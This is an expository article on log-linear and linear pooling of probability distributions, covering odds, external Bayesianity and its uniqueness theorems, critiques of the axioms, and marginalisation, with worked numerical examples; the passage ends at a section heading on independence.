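# Log-linear pooling of beliefs in decision analysis and social learning

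## The linear and log-linear pools

Log-linear pooling combines several people's probabilities into a single distribution. For each outcome, it takes a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The need to combine opinions arises when, for example, a climate panel owes a government one report although its members disagree, or a jury needs a shared view of the facts before it can reach a verdict. Dietrich and List (2014) begin with cases like these in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* and observe that even mild disagreement leaves no obvious way to merge the opinions.

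The linear pool, the familiar way to combine probabilities, averages them. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* lists meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis among the fields that rely on it. The main alternative is the log-linear pool. Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, want it to provide a summary of expert judgement that someone can defend and act on. Researchers in social learning study how people or devices in a network influence one another's beliefs. They call their version log-linear learning, and they want a model of that influence simple enough to work out whether the network's members end up believing the truth.

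### Odds, evidence and divergence

The log-linear pool is easiest to follow in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of 4 give log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero, and a probability of 0.3 has log-odds of ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

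The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If a patient's probability of disease was 0.3 before the test, the new odds after a positive result are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of about 0.56. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, here −0.85 + 1.10 = 0.25, so each independent piece of evidence moves the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever their starting value.

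One more quantity measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) from p to q is the expected loss in this score from using q when p is correct:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all outcomes x of p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)]

If the correct probability of rain is 0.8 and a forecaster says 0.3, the loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53. If the correct probability is 0.3 and the forecaster says 0.8, the loss is about 0.58. The divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters.

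### The two definitions

Let n people report distributions p₁, …, pₙ over the same finite set of outcomes, and give them weights w₁, …, wₙ that are not negative and sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

p(x) = w₁·p₁(x) + w₂·p₂(x) + … + wₙ·pₙ(x)

The log-linear pool is the weighted geometric mean, divided by a constant Z:

p(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ · p₂(x)^w₂ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same product over all outcomes. For a continuous quantity, densities replace probabilities and Z becomes an integral. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives a weighted arithmetic mean of the log probabilities, minus ln Z, hence the name "log-linear".

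The division by Z is necessary because geometric means of probabilities do not generally sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.5. The geometric mean of their probabilities is about 0.438 for eradication and about 0.458 against it. Dividing the first by the sum of the two, 0.896, gives a log-linear pool of about 0.489 for eradication. If the third epidemiologist works on something other than polio and receives a weight of one fifth, against two fifths for each of the others, the linear pool falls to 0.46 and the log-linear pool to about 0.44.

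A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so Z is never greater than one. It equals one only when everyone with a positive weight reports the same distribution, and it shrinks as the reports move apart. Z must be greater than zero, so at least one outcome must have a positive probability in every report. Dietrich and List ensure this by requiring everyone to give every outcome a positive probability.

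### Two outcomes

When there are only two outcomes, Z cancels from the ratio of their pooled probabilities. What remains is that the pooled odds are the weighted geometric mean of the individual odds, and so the pooled log-odds are the weighted arithmetic mean of the individual log-odds:

pooled log-odds = w₁ · (log-odds of person 1) + … + wₙ · (log-odds of person n)

Suppose two people with equal weights put the probability of an event at 0.3 and 0.8. The linear pool is (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. For the log-linear pool, the two log-odds are −0.85 and 1.39, and their mean is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57. Normalizing the geometric means gives the same answer, since √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.490, √(0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.374, and 0.490/(0.490 + 0.374) ≈ 0.57. The log-linear pool is higher than the linear pool here because 0.8 is further from one half than 0.3 is, and the log-odds scale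 stretches distances as probabilities approach zero or one.

The choice of rule hardly matters in this example, but it matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose one person says 0.5 and another says 0.01. The linear pool is 0.255 and the log-linear pool is about 0.09. If the second person says 0.001 instead, the linear pool barely moves, to 0.2505, while the log-linear pool drops to about 0.03. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on whether the second person can tell one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

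*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* also interprets averaging log-odds in terms of evidence. If everyone began at even odds, a person's current log-odds are the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of the evidence that person has seen. The log-linear pool averages these sums, while the multiplicative pool adds them by giving every report a weight of one.

### More than two outcomes

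With three or more outcomes, the log-linear pool's ratio between any two outcomes still depends only on the ratios that the individuals assign to those two. The linear pool lacks this property. For example, one person might give outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, while another gives them 0.08, 0.32 and 0.60. The first thinks A is four times as likely as B, and the second thinks the reverse. With equal weights, the log-linear pool makes A and B equally likely, at about 0.33 each, while the linear pool gives 0.40 to A and 0.25 to B. The linear pool favours A over B only because the second person has put most of their probability on C.

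*Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) lists a property of this kind, called relative propensity consistency, among the log-linear pool's attractions. But the log-linear pool lacks a corresponding advantage of the linear pool, whose probability for an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event. Under the log-linear pool, every outcome affects every other through the normalizing constant Z.

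### Normal distributions

The two rules differ most visibly on continuous quantities. Suppose two equally weighted experts describe an unknown number by normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4.

For the log-linear pool, average the logarithms of the two densities. Apart from constants, these are −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2, and their average is

−[x² + (x − 4)²]/4 = −(x − 2)²/2 − 2

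The first term is the logarithm of a normal density with mean 2 and variance 1, again apart from a constant. The extra −2 is also a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the pool is normal with mean 2 and variance 1.

The linear pool also has mean 2, but it has two peaks, near 0 and 4. Its variance is 5, which is the experts' own variance of 1 plus 4 for the squared distance of each expert's mean from the pooled mean. The linear pool, like each expert, assigns about 16% probability to the interval from 1 to 3, while the log-linear pool assigns it about 68%.

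Which answer is better depends on why the experts disagree. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, point out that the linear pool follows from supposing that exactly one of the reported distributions is correct, with each weight the probability that its distribution is the correct one. If the experts hold rival theories, one of which is true, the pool should have two peaks, and a peak at 2 makes no sense. If both have measured the same thing with some error, a value in the middle is reasonable, but a variance of 1 is still questionable. Two experts who both reported a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 would produce exactly the same log-linear pool, so the pooled distribution doesn't show that these experts' means were four standard deviations apart. Z does reflect the disagreement, since it is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 here and 1 when the experts agree, but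 rescaling discards it.

Engineers who track moving objects with several sensors meet the same trade-off. Koliander and colleagues report that log-linear pooling suffers more when a sensor misses a target, while linear pooling suffers more from clutter, meaning signals that come from no target. This is because one very low density makes a product small, whereas a spurious peak remains in an average. The same survey describes a family of power means that includes the linear and log-linear pools and compromises between them. The rule halfway between the two averages square roots, and it pools the reports of 0.3 and 0.8 to about 0.558.

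The calculation with two normal distributions extends to any number of them, with any variances. Write the precision of a distribution, the reciprocal of its variance, as τ. The logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic in x in which x² has the coefficient −τ/2 and x has the coefficient τμ, where μ is the mean. Averaging the logarithms averages the coefficients, so the log-linear pool is normal with

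τ = w₁τ₁ + … + wₙτₙ

μ = (w₁τ₁μ₁ + … + wₙτₙμₙ) / τ

The log-linear pool averages the precisions, and each mean counts in proportion to its weight times its precision. Suppose the expert centred on 4 has a variance of 4 instead of 1. With equal weights, the pooled precision is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, the variance is 1.6 and the mean is 0.8, much nearer to the more confident expert's mean. The linear pool's mean doesn't depend on the experts' variances, so it stays at 2, while its variance rises to 6.5. In several dimensions, the log-linear calculation is a standard engineering technique called covariance intersection.

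Carvalho and colleagues give a general rule for distributions in the exponential family, which includes many common ones. When the distributions being pooled have the same form, the log-linear pool keeps that form and averages their parameters. The beta distribution, often used for an unknown proportion, has two parameters that behave roughly like counts of successes and failures. With equal weights, pooling beta distributions with parameters (2, 8) and (8, 2) gives a beta distribution with parameters (5, 5). The linear pool of the same pair has two humps, one near 0 and one near 1.

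The log-linear pool also has a single peak for many distributions other than the normal. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upwards, as with normal, exponential and uniform densities. Every log-concave density has a single peak (or a single flat top) and tails that fall away quickly. A weighted average of concave functions is concave, so the log-linear pool of log-concave densities is always log-concave. This is convenient for computation, since some sampling algorithms depend on log-concavity. Carvalho and colleagues also state that no other pooling operator always preserves it. That is too strong as worded, because the normalised product of log-concave densities is log-concave too. The example of means 0 and 4 does show that the linear pool can destroy log-concavity.

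### Origins and names

The linear pool is the older rule. Dietrich and List trace it to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that must make a single decision and agrees on how much each result is worth but not on how probable it is. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) credits the log-linear pool to Michael Bacharach's work of 1972 and 1975. Later surveys trace the formula to the economist Peter Hammond, from whom Bacharach took it. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) strengthened the case for the log-linear pool by showing that, under certain regularity conditions, it is the only externally Bayesian rule, meaning that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling.

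The rule has since acquired many names. Decision analysts say "log-linear pool", as in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*. Statisticians tend to write "logarithmic opinion pool", and philosophers "geometric pooling". Forecasters who deal with yes-or-no questions call it the geometric mean of odds. Engineers use "Chernoff fusion" and "geometric mean density", among other names. In machine learning, *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the averaging of logits, the unnormalised log probabilities that a classifier computes, and also calls it "multiplicative" aggregation and a "product of experts". Those last two names are ambiguous, because other researchers use them for the multiplicative pool, in which every weight is one. For two normal distributions of variance 1, the multiplicative pool has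 variance one half, whereas a log-linear pool with weights that sum to one has variance 1, so it helps to check what the exponents sum to before comparing results.

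## Updating before or after pooling

A group often learns something more after pooling its members' probabilities. Two doctors might pool their probabilities that a patient has a disease and then see a test result. They can apply Bayes' rule to the pooled probability, or they can each update their own probabilities and then pool the results. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both methods always give the same distribution.

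The statistician Albert Madansky introduced this property in 1964 in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He proposed an axiom of group rationality under which the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single person who follows Bayes' rule. The axiom has since been given many other names, and Yang (2024) lists "prior-to-posterior coherence" and "data independence preservation" among them in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*. Some economists who model social learning assume it under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

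### Why the log-linear pool has the property

Let L(x) be the probability of the evidence if x is the true outcome, and suppose for now that everyone agrees on L. Updating a distribution p means multiplying each p(x) by L(x) and rescaling the results to sum to one. Apart from the rescaling, the log-linear pool of the updated reports is

[p₁(x)·L(x)]^w₁ · … · [pₙ(x)·L(x)]^wₙ = p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ · L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

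The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(x). The right-hand side is therefore the pool of the original reports times L(x), which is proportional to what the group gets by pooling first and updating afterwards. Two proportional distributions must be identical, since both sum to one, so updating before pooling gives the same result.

Suppose the doctors put the probability of disease at 0.3 and 0.8, and the patient then tests positive on a test with a likelihood ratio of 3. Pooling first gives odds of √(3/7 × 4) ≈ 1.31, which the test raises to 3.93. Updating first gives the doctors odds of 9/7 and 12, and their geometric mean is also 3.93, a probability of about 0.80. The linear and multiplicative pools give different answers in different orders:

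| Rule (equal weights) | Before the test | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear pool | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The order matters for the linear pool because updating the pool changes its weights. With the test from the previous section, which is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it, the first doctor expected a positive result with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the second with probability 0.78. Applying Bayes' rule to the linear pool multiplies each doctor's weight by the probability the doctor gave the evidence, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights go from one half each to 0.381 and 0.619, and the updated pool is 0.381 × 0.5625 + 0.619 × 0.923 ≈ 0.79. If the doctors update separately, their weights stay equal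 and the average is 0.74. The order makes no difference to the linear pool when every member gave the evidence the same probability.

The multiplicative pool fails for another reason. If the weights in the formula above sum to s, pooling after the update raises the shared likelihood to the power s. The multiplicative pool of two reports has s = 2, so it counts one test result twice, treating a likelihood ratio of 3 as 9. With s = ½, the ratio would be treated as √3. A sum above one makes sense if the members have separate evidence, but the sum has to be exactly one for evidence they all share.

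### Ruling outcomes out

Some evidence only eliminates outcomes, so the likelihood L is one for the outcomes that remain and zero for the rest. Zero and one don't change when raised to a positive power, so updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after, even if the weights don't sum to one, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

In the earlier example, two people gave outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) and (0.08, 0.32, 0.60). If they learn that C is false, their probabilities for A become 0.8 and 0.2. The log-linear and multiplicative pools both give A a probability of one half, whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives A one half if they update first, but 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.62 if they pool first.

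This explains why, as the previous section noted, the pooled ratio between two outcomes depends only on the members' ratios for those two. Ruling out all other outcomes leaves these ratios unchanged. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) treats this stability when hypotheses are eliminated as a key property of log-linear pooling.

Conversely, Dietrich (2019) shows in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that with three or more outcomes, only weighted geometric rules give the same result whether outcomes are ruled out before or after pooling. The result assumes two mild conditions, that the pool changes continuously with the reports and that it is uniform when everyone reports the uniform distribution. Dietrich presents this result as a corrected version of the main result in "Groupthink", a 2015 paper by Russell and colleagues.

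The core of the argument is short. Write r for the list of the members' log ratios between A and B, and t for their log ratios between B and C. Their log ratios between A and C are then r + t. The pool's log ratios add up in the same way, so if f turns the members' log ratios into the pool's, then

f(r + t) = f(r) + f(t)

The condition about uniform reports ensures f is the same for every pair of outcomes. The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are weighted sums, f(r) = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. A weighted sum of log ratios gives the geometric formula, with weights that need not sum to one. Dietrich allows reports that contain zeros, as long as at least one outcome has a positive probability in every report. This excludes negative weights, since a person with a negative weight who gave an outcome zero probability would make its pooled probability one.

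The weights have to sum to one only when the group must also handle evidence that lies outside its list of outcomes. Dietrich's example is a group with probabilities for the weather but none for what the radio will forecast. A forecast of rain rules out no weather, so the group must represent it with a likelihood. Dietrich proves that if pooling commutes with updating on all shared evidence of this kind, and the same two conditions hold, the pool must be log-linear. If the group assigned probabilities to every combination of weather and forecast, hearing the forecast would rule combinations out, and the weights could have any positive sum.

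### The uniqueness theorems

Statisticians had proved narrower results much earlier. Genest's 1984 theorem covers continuous quantities with densities that are positive everywhere. It assumes that, apart from rescaling, the pooled density at each point depends only on the members' densities at that point, and in the same way at every point. Genest showed that the only externally Bayesian rules of this form are log-linear pools with non-negative weights that sum to one.

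Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, relaxed that assumption so that the dependence could vary from point to point. As Faria and Smith set out the result, it also requires that the set of outcomes can be split into at least four parts that are not negligible. The externally Bayesian rules are then

p(x) = g(x) · p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

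where g is any bounded positive function and the weights sum to one but may be negative.

The function g acts like a fixed extra opinion that doesn't come from anyone in the group. If g doubles the odds of disease, two doctors who both say 0.5 get a pooled probability of 2/3. Unanimity requires that pooling identical distributions give back the same distribution. This forces g to be constant, so it no longer affects the result.

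Requiring unanimity does not rule out negative weights. With weights of −1 and 2, two identical reports still pool to the same value, but reports of 0.3 and 0.8 pool to 0.97, and lowering the first report to 0.2 raises the result further. For continuous quantities, Koliander and colleagues note that negative weights cannot occur, because the formula would sometimes fail to produce a density. For example, if the two densities are normal with mean zero and variances 1 and ¼, weights of 2 and −1 give a function that grows like exp(x²), which cannot be rescaled to integrate to one. For a finite set of outcomes, ruling out negative weights takes a further requirement, such as that the pooled probability never falls when a member's probability rises.

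Dropping the pointwise assumption allows still more rules. Dietrich and List describe log-linear pools whose weights depend on the reports. Such a pool is externally Bayesian as long as shared evidence never changes the weights. For a yes-or-no question, shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so it does not change the differences between them. A rule could therefore use equal weights when two people's log-odds differ by less than 2, and otherwise give the first person a weight of 0.9. If they report 0.3 and 0.8, their log-odds differ by 2.23 both before and after the test, so the weights stay the same. The rule pools the reports to 0.35 and, once the test is positive, to 0.62, whether updating comes before or after pooling.

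The 1986 characterisation does not cover yes-or-no questions, because they have only two possible outcomes. The pointwise assumption adds no restriction in this case, since the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". With more outcomes, the assumption excludes weights that depend on the whole set of reports, but it is hard to defend as a principle of rationality. Faria and Smith call it "strong and rather arbitrary", and Dietrich and List think that no fully compelling set of axioms yet singles out the log-linear pool. Dietrich's later theorem replaces the assumption by allowing evidence that can rule outcomes out, which is easier to justify.

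Papers that use the pool often omit these conditions. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes a way to elicit prior distributions with language models and combine them, describes the log-linear pool as the only externally Bayesian rule without stating any further assumption. The rule with a weight of 0.9 is a counterexample to this claim.

### Should the order matter?

Dietrich and List defend the axiom as a safeguard against manipulation. If the two doctors use the linear pool, the final probability of disease is 0.79 when they pool before seeing the test result and 0.74 when they pool after. If the hospital treats patients whose probability exceeds 0.75, whoever controls when the doctors see the result also controls whether the patient is treated. That person may have no bad motives and only want to "improve" the group's opinion.

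Faria and Smith cite an example of this from the decision analyst Howard Raiffa, whose 1968 book described people trying to gain influence by insisting that the group pool before it knows the outcome of an experiment. The linear pool's shifting weights explain why. The second doctor's weight rises to 0.62 after a positive test and falls to 0.30 after a negative one. The second doctor expects a positive result with probability 0.78, and so expects an average weight of 0.78 × 0.62 + 0.22 × 0.30 ≈ 0.55. The same calculation for the first doctor also gives 0.55. Each expects to predict the result better than the other, so each would rather pool early.

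A group could prevent this by fixing the timing in advance, for instance by always pooling its members' latest probabilities. But its beliefs would still be inconsistent over time, and a bookmaker could exploit that. Suppose the doctors trade bets at the linear pool's probabilities. Before the test, they would pay £78.57 for a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has the disease, with a refund if the test is negative. If the test is positive, they pool again and sell the ticket for £74.28, a loss of £4.29. Before the test, the bookmaker also sells them a bet that pays £4.29 if the test is positive, for £2.70, which they consider a fair price. They then lose £2.70 whatever the test result. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Dietrich uses this argument to defend group updating by Bayes' rule. The argument matters for an investment committee that trades repeatedly at its pooled probabilities,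 but much less for a panel that reports once and disbands.

Faria and Smith also cite a practical advantage that Genest pointed out. If the members agree on an externally Bayesian pool, they need not meet again when new data arrive, because anyone can update the group's distribution for them.

All of this assumes that members agree on what the evidence means. When they disagree, the log-linear pool averages their log-likelihood ratios in the same way as their log-odds. Yang describes two experts, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether a patient is healthy but both think a good test result is as likely as a bad one. After a good result, Alice's probability that the patient is healthy is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.8. After a bad result, they would have been 0.5 and 0. Alice must therefore have started at 0.7 and Bob at 0.4, so the good result multiplies Alice's odds by about 3.9 and Bob's by 6.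 Pooling their final opinions with equal weights gives odds of √(9 × 4) = 6, or a probability of 0.86. The group would get the same result by updating its initial pool, 0.56, with a likelihood ratio of √(3.9 × 6) ≈ 4.8. Koliander and colleagues use the term generalized Bayesianity for the general property that pooling updated reports is equivalent to updating the pool on some combined likelihood.

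The group can therefore update consistently only if it knows how each member interprets the result. If it knows only their probabilities of health and the published accuracy of the test, it cannot reproduce what its members would conclude. The group can avoid this problem by pooling probabilities for all four combinations of health and test result, since a good result then rules out two of them. This also gives 0.86, but the group's initial probability of health is 0.50 instead of 0.56, because the log-linear pool lacks marginalisation, the property that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same probabilities.

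People can also share an experience without being able to state its likelihood, as when two witnesses glimpse a coat in bad light. Jeffrey conditioning, a generalisation of Bayes' rule, handles this by changing the probabilities of some events while leaving the probabilities conditional on them unchanged. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proves that a pooling rule for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning, provided that the experience is described by how much it multiplies the odds. Describing it by the final probabilities does not work. If the glimpse raises one witness's probability for a colour from 0.3 to 0.9 and the other's for the same colour from 0.8 to 0.9, it multiplies the first witness's odds by 21 and the second's by 2.25.

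The axiom also assumes that all members learn the same evidence. Dietrich proves that no rule can commute with updating on every likelihood both when all members learn it and when only one does. Commuting in the shared case requires weights that sum to one, while the private case requires every weight to equal one. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) makes the related point that external Bayesianity does not apply to statistical models fitted to different data.

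Yang's main objection applies even when everyone shares the evidence and agrees on its likelihood. Shared evidence can show which expert is more reliable. In one of Yang's examples, Alice thinks that there is probably no disease outbreak and Bob is certain that there is a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, either mild or severe. Alice had given an outbreak a probability of only 0.1, so the group has reason to trust her less, but a rule that uses only their updated opinions cannot take this into account.

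The zeros in Yang's numbers leave the log-linear pool undefined, but small changes remove them. Suppose Alice assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to no outbreak, a mild outbreak and a severe outbreak, while Bob assigns 0.01, 0.099 and 0.891. Once they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice is 90% sure that it is mild and Bob is 90% sure that it is severe. The log-linear pool gives a mild outbreak 50% whether they update before or after pooling, although Bob had given an outbreak 99% and Alice only 10%. If they update after pooling, the linear pool gives a mild outbreak only 17%, because updating raises Bob's weight to 91%. This shift of weight makes the linear pool violate the axiom, but here it is a sensible response to the evidence.

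How much this matters depends on whether the evidence is informative about the experts. One surprising observation should change the weights little if a group has known its members' records for years, but if the group knows nothing about them, a prediction that failed this badly may be the best information it has. The axiom forbids using that failure to change the weights at all, which seems too strong as a general requirement of rationality.

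Yang also proves that the axiom conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its experts do, and that it values an option more whenever all its experts come to value it more. With three or more outcomes, the only way to satisfy the axiom as well is to adopt one expert's beliefs every time. The log-linear pool satisfies the axiom without doing this, but because it fails marginalisation, it can rank two bets differently from everyone in the group. Yang therefore recommends a weaker axiom, under which updating and pooling must commute only when the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of the event that occurred. This axiom and the two conditions about preferences lead to the linear pool.

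Another solution is to keep the whole set of weighted averages of the members' distributions instead of choosing one, a rule that Stewart and Ojea Quintana study in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*. For the two doctors, this set is the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 before the positive test and from 0.56 to 0.92 after it, whether they pool or update first. The order doesn't matter because, although updating shifts the weights, the set already contains every possible weighting. However, the resulting group opinion is too vague to determine whether the patient's probability exceeds 0.75.

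The statistician Dennis Lindley complained in 1985 that log-linear pools require a group to fix its weights in advance, when it ought to favour its better forecasters as evidence about them arrives. Faria and Smith respond by applying the axiom to one variable at a time. Their group agrees on which variables directly influence which others, then pools its probabilities for each variable given those that influence it. A meteorologist could then have most of the weight on rainfall and an agronomist most of the weight on the harvest given the rainfall, and the agronomist's weight could itself depend on how much rain fell. The order of pooling and updating still doesn't matter for evidence that bears on one variable and its direct influences. The method allows for expertise that differs between subjects, but it requires the group to agree on the influences between variables first.

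### The dispute over axioms in 1986

Lindley and others also questioned whether anyone should choose a pooling rule by axioms. Morris (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, had proposed axioms for combining experts' probabilities and derived a new method from them. In 1986 *Management Science* published four papers about Morris's proposal, along with a rejoinder. In the introduction, *Expert Resolution*, Robert Winkler discussed both the axiomatic approach and a modelling approach, in which someone works out how the experts formed their opinions. In *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, Lindley argued that one of Morris's axioms was unsatisfactory and led to a conflict between the discrete and continuous cases that disappeared in a coherent approach.

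*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the field. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, made the more basic criticism that a pooled distribution is not the belief of any individual, so it need not behave as an individual's beliefs should. If that is right, failing to update by Bayes' rule or to satisfy marginalisation is not a flaw in a pool.

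The alternative that Lindley favoured is the supra-Bayesian approach. A decision maker treats the experts' reports as data and updates on them:

p(x given the reports) ∝ p(x) · probability of these reports if x is true

Suppose the decision maker starts at even odds. Past records show that the first expert reports 0.3 half as often when the event happens as when it doesn't, and that the second reports 0.8 three times as often. If their errors are independent, the odds become ½ × 3 = 1.5, a probability of 0.6. If their errors are related, the decision maker needs to know how often those two reports occur together. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this approach well grounded in Bayesian theory, but notes that it requires a joint distribution over everyone's beliefs. Few decision makers have the records to estimate one, whereas a pool needs only the reports and a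 set of weights.

Dietrich replies that the supra-Bayesian approach gives the belief of an outside planner, whereas a group's belief should depend only on what its members believe. The planner's probabilities also do not necessarily change by Bayes' rule when the members learn something. The reply is convincing for a jury or a committee that must hold a position of its own. It has less force in decision analysis, where the client who hired the experts and will make the decision is usually the outside planner.

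Recent simulations support the critics on one point. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) concludes that the axioms describe formal properties of the rules and cannot determine which rule is correct for a given way of producing the reports. The paper specified several ways that two reports and an outcome could arise, then derived which formula gives the correct probability in each case. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the linear pool's 0.55 is correct if exactly one report applies, as in the situation described earlier, and each is equally likely to be that one. The multiplicative pool's 0.63 is correct if the reports come from independent evidence and both people started at even odds. The log-linear pool's 0.57 is correct if, in addition, both people exaggerated by doubling their log-odds.

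## Merged outcomes and zero probabilities

The log-linear pool depends on how people divide up the outcomes, though not on the order of pooling and updating. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to outcomes A, B and C, and another assigns (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both give A a probability of 0.5, but the log-linear pool with equal weights gives A about 0.56. If the experts merge B and C into "not A" before pooling, the pool gives A 0.5. The rule therefore lacks the marginalisation property. The linear pool gives A 0.5 in both cases.

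### Where the extra probability comes from

The geometric means are 0.5 for A and √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for each of B and C. These sum to 0.9 rather than 1. The shortfall comes entirely from the disagreement over B and C, but rescaling spreads it over all three outcomes in proportion to their geometric means, adding 0.056 to A and 0.022 to each of B and C.

This happens because a person's probability for an outcome within a larger event M is the probability of M times the probability of that outcome given M. Adding up the geometric means of all the outcomes in M therefore gives

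P₁(M)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(M)^wₙ · Z_M

where Z_M is the constant Z for the log-linear pool of the members' distributions within M. If the group had merged M into one outcome first, it would have used the same expression without Z_M. Leaving M divided therefore multiplies its odds against any undivided outcome by Z_M, which is below one unless everyone divides M in the same proportions. In the example, if A is false, the experts' probabilities for B and C are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so Z_M = 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. The odds of A rise from 1 to 1/0.8 = 1.25, a probability of 0.56.

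Merging outcomes before pooling often changes the result only slightly. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one person gives heavy rain, light rain and no rain probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while another swaps the first two figures. The pooled probability of no rain is about 0.515, or 0.5 if the two rain outcomes are merged first. But if the two people give the three outcomes probabilities of (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.001, 0.499), the pooled probability of the first outcome is about 0.92, although both give it 0.5.

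The increase in A's probability is sometimes justified. If A, B and C are suspects, one detective may have evidence that C is innocent and another may have separate evidence that B is innocent, so their combined evidence points to A. But if the experts have the same evidence and interpret it differently, it is hard to see why their disagreement over B and C should make A more likely.

### The conflict with consistent updating

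In 1981 Kevin McConway proved that marginalisation is equivalent to requiring that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. With three or more outcomes, the only rules that satisfy this requirement and unanimity are linear pools with fixed weights. Dietrich and List set out this theorem, which János Aczél and Carl Wagner also proved.

The heart of the proof is an equation that also appeared in Dietrich's argument for geometric rules. Let x and y list the members' probabilities for two events that cannot both happen. Their probabilities for "one or the other" are then x + y. If D turns such a list into the pooled probability, and does so in the same way for every event, as the theorem's conditions ensure, then

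D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

Since probabilities cannot be negative, D has to be a weighted sum with non-negative weights, and unanimity makes the weights sum to one. The equation leads to the linear pool when applied to probabilities and to geometric rules when applied to log ratios. With only two outcomes, the log-linear pool also satisfies the requirement, because the only outcomes to merge are an event and its complement. Without unanimity, the rule may also include a fixed distribution that belongs to nobody in the group, as Koliander and colleagues show for densities.

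Genest showed that marginalisation and external Bayesianity are incompatible unless the group ignores all opinions but one. Koliander and colleagues prove this for continuous quantities with positive densities. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, derive a version for finite lists of at least three outcomes, where the only evidence people can receive is that some outcomes are false. They reason that if everyone gives an event zero probability, learning that it is false changes nobody's opinion. A rule that updates consistently must then leave the pool unchanged, so the pool must also give the event zero probability. Together with marginalisation, this means the pool must be linear, and a linear pool updates consistently only if one person has all the weight.

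A weaker requirement than marginalisation is that when everyone gives an event the same probability, the pool should too. Russell and colleagues show that no rule for two people can meet this requirement while treating them alike and updating consistently. Together, these requirements would force the group to take the arithmetic mean of its members' ratios of one outcome's probability to another's whenever both members think the first outcome is at least as likely as the second. Suppose the members report (1/5, 1/5, 3/5) and (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). Their ratios of the second outcome to the first are 1 and 3, and their ratios of the third to the second are 3 and 1, so the mean is 2 in both cases. The group would then have to think the third outcome four times as likely as the first, but both members think it is three times as likely.

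Geometric means avoid the contradiction, since √3 × √3 = 3. But the pooled probability of an event sometimes differs from the one everyone agrees on. This must also happen under any other rule that treats two people alike and updates consistently.

### Judgements of independence

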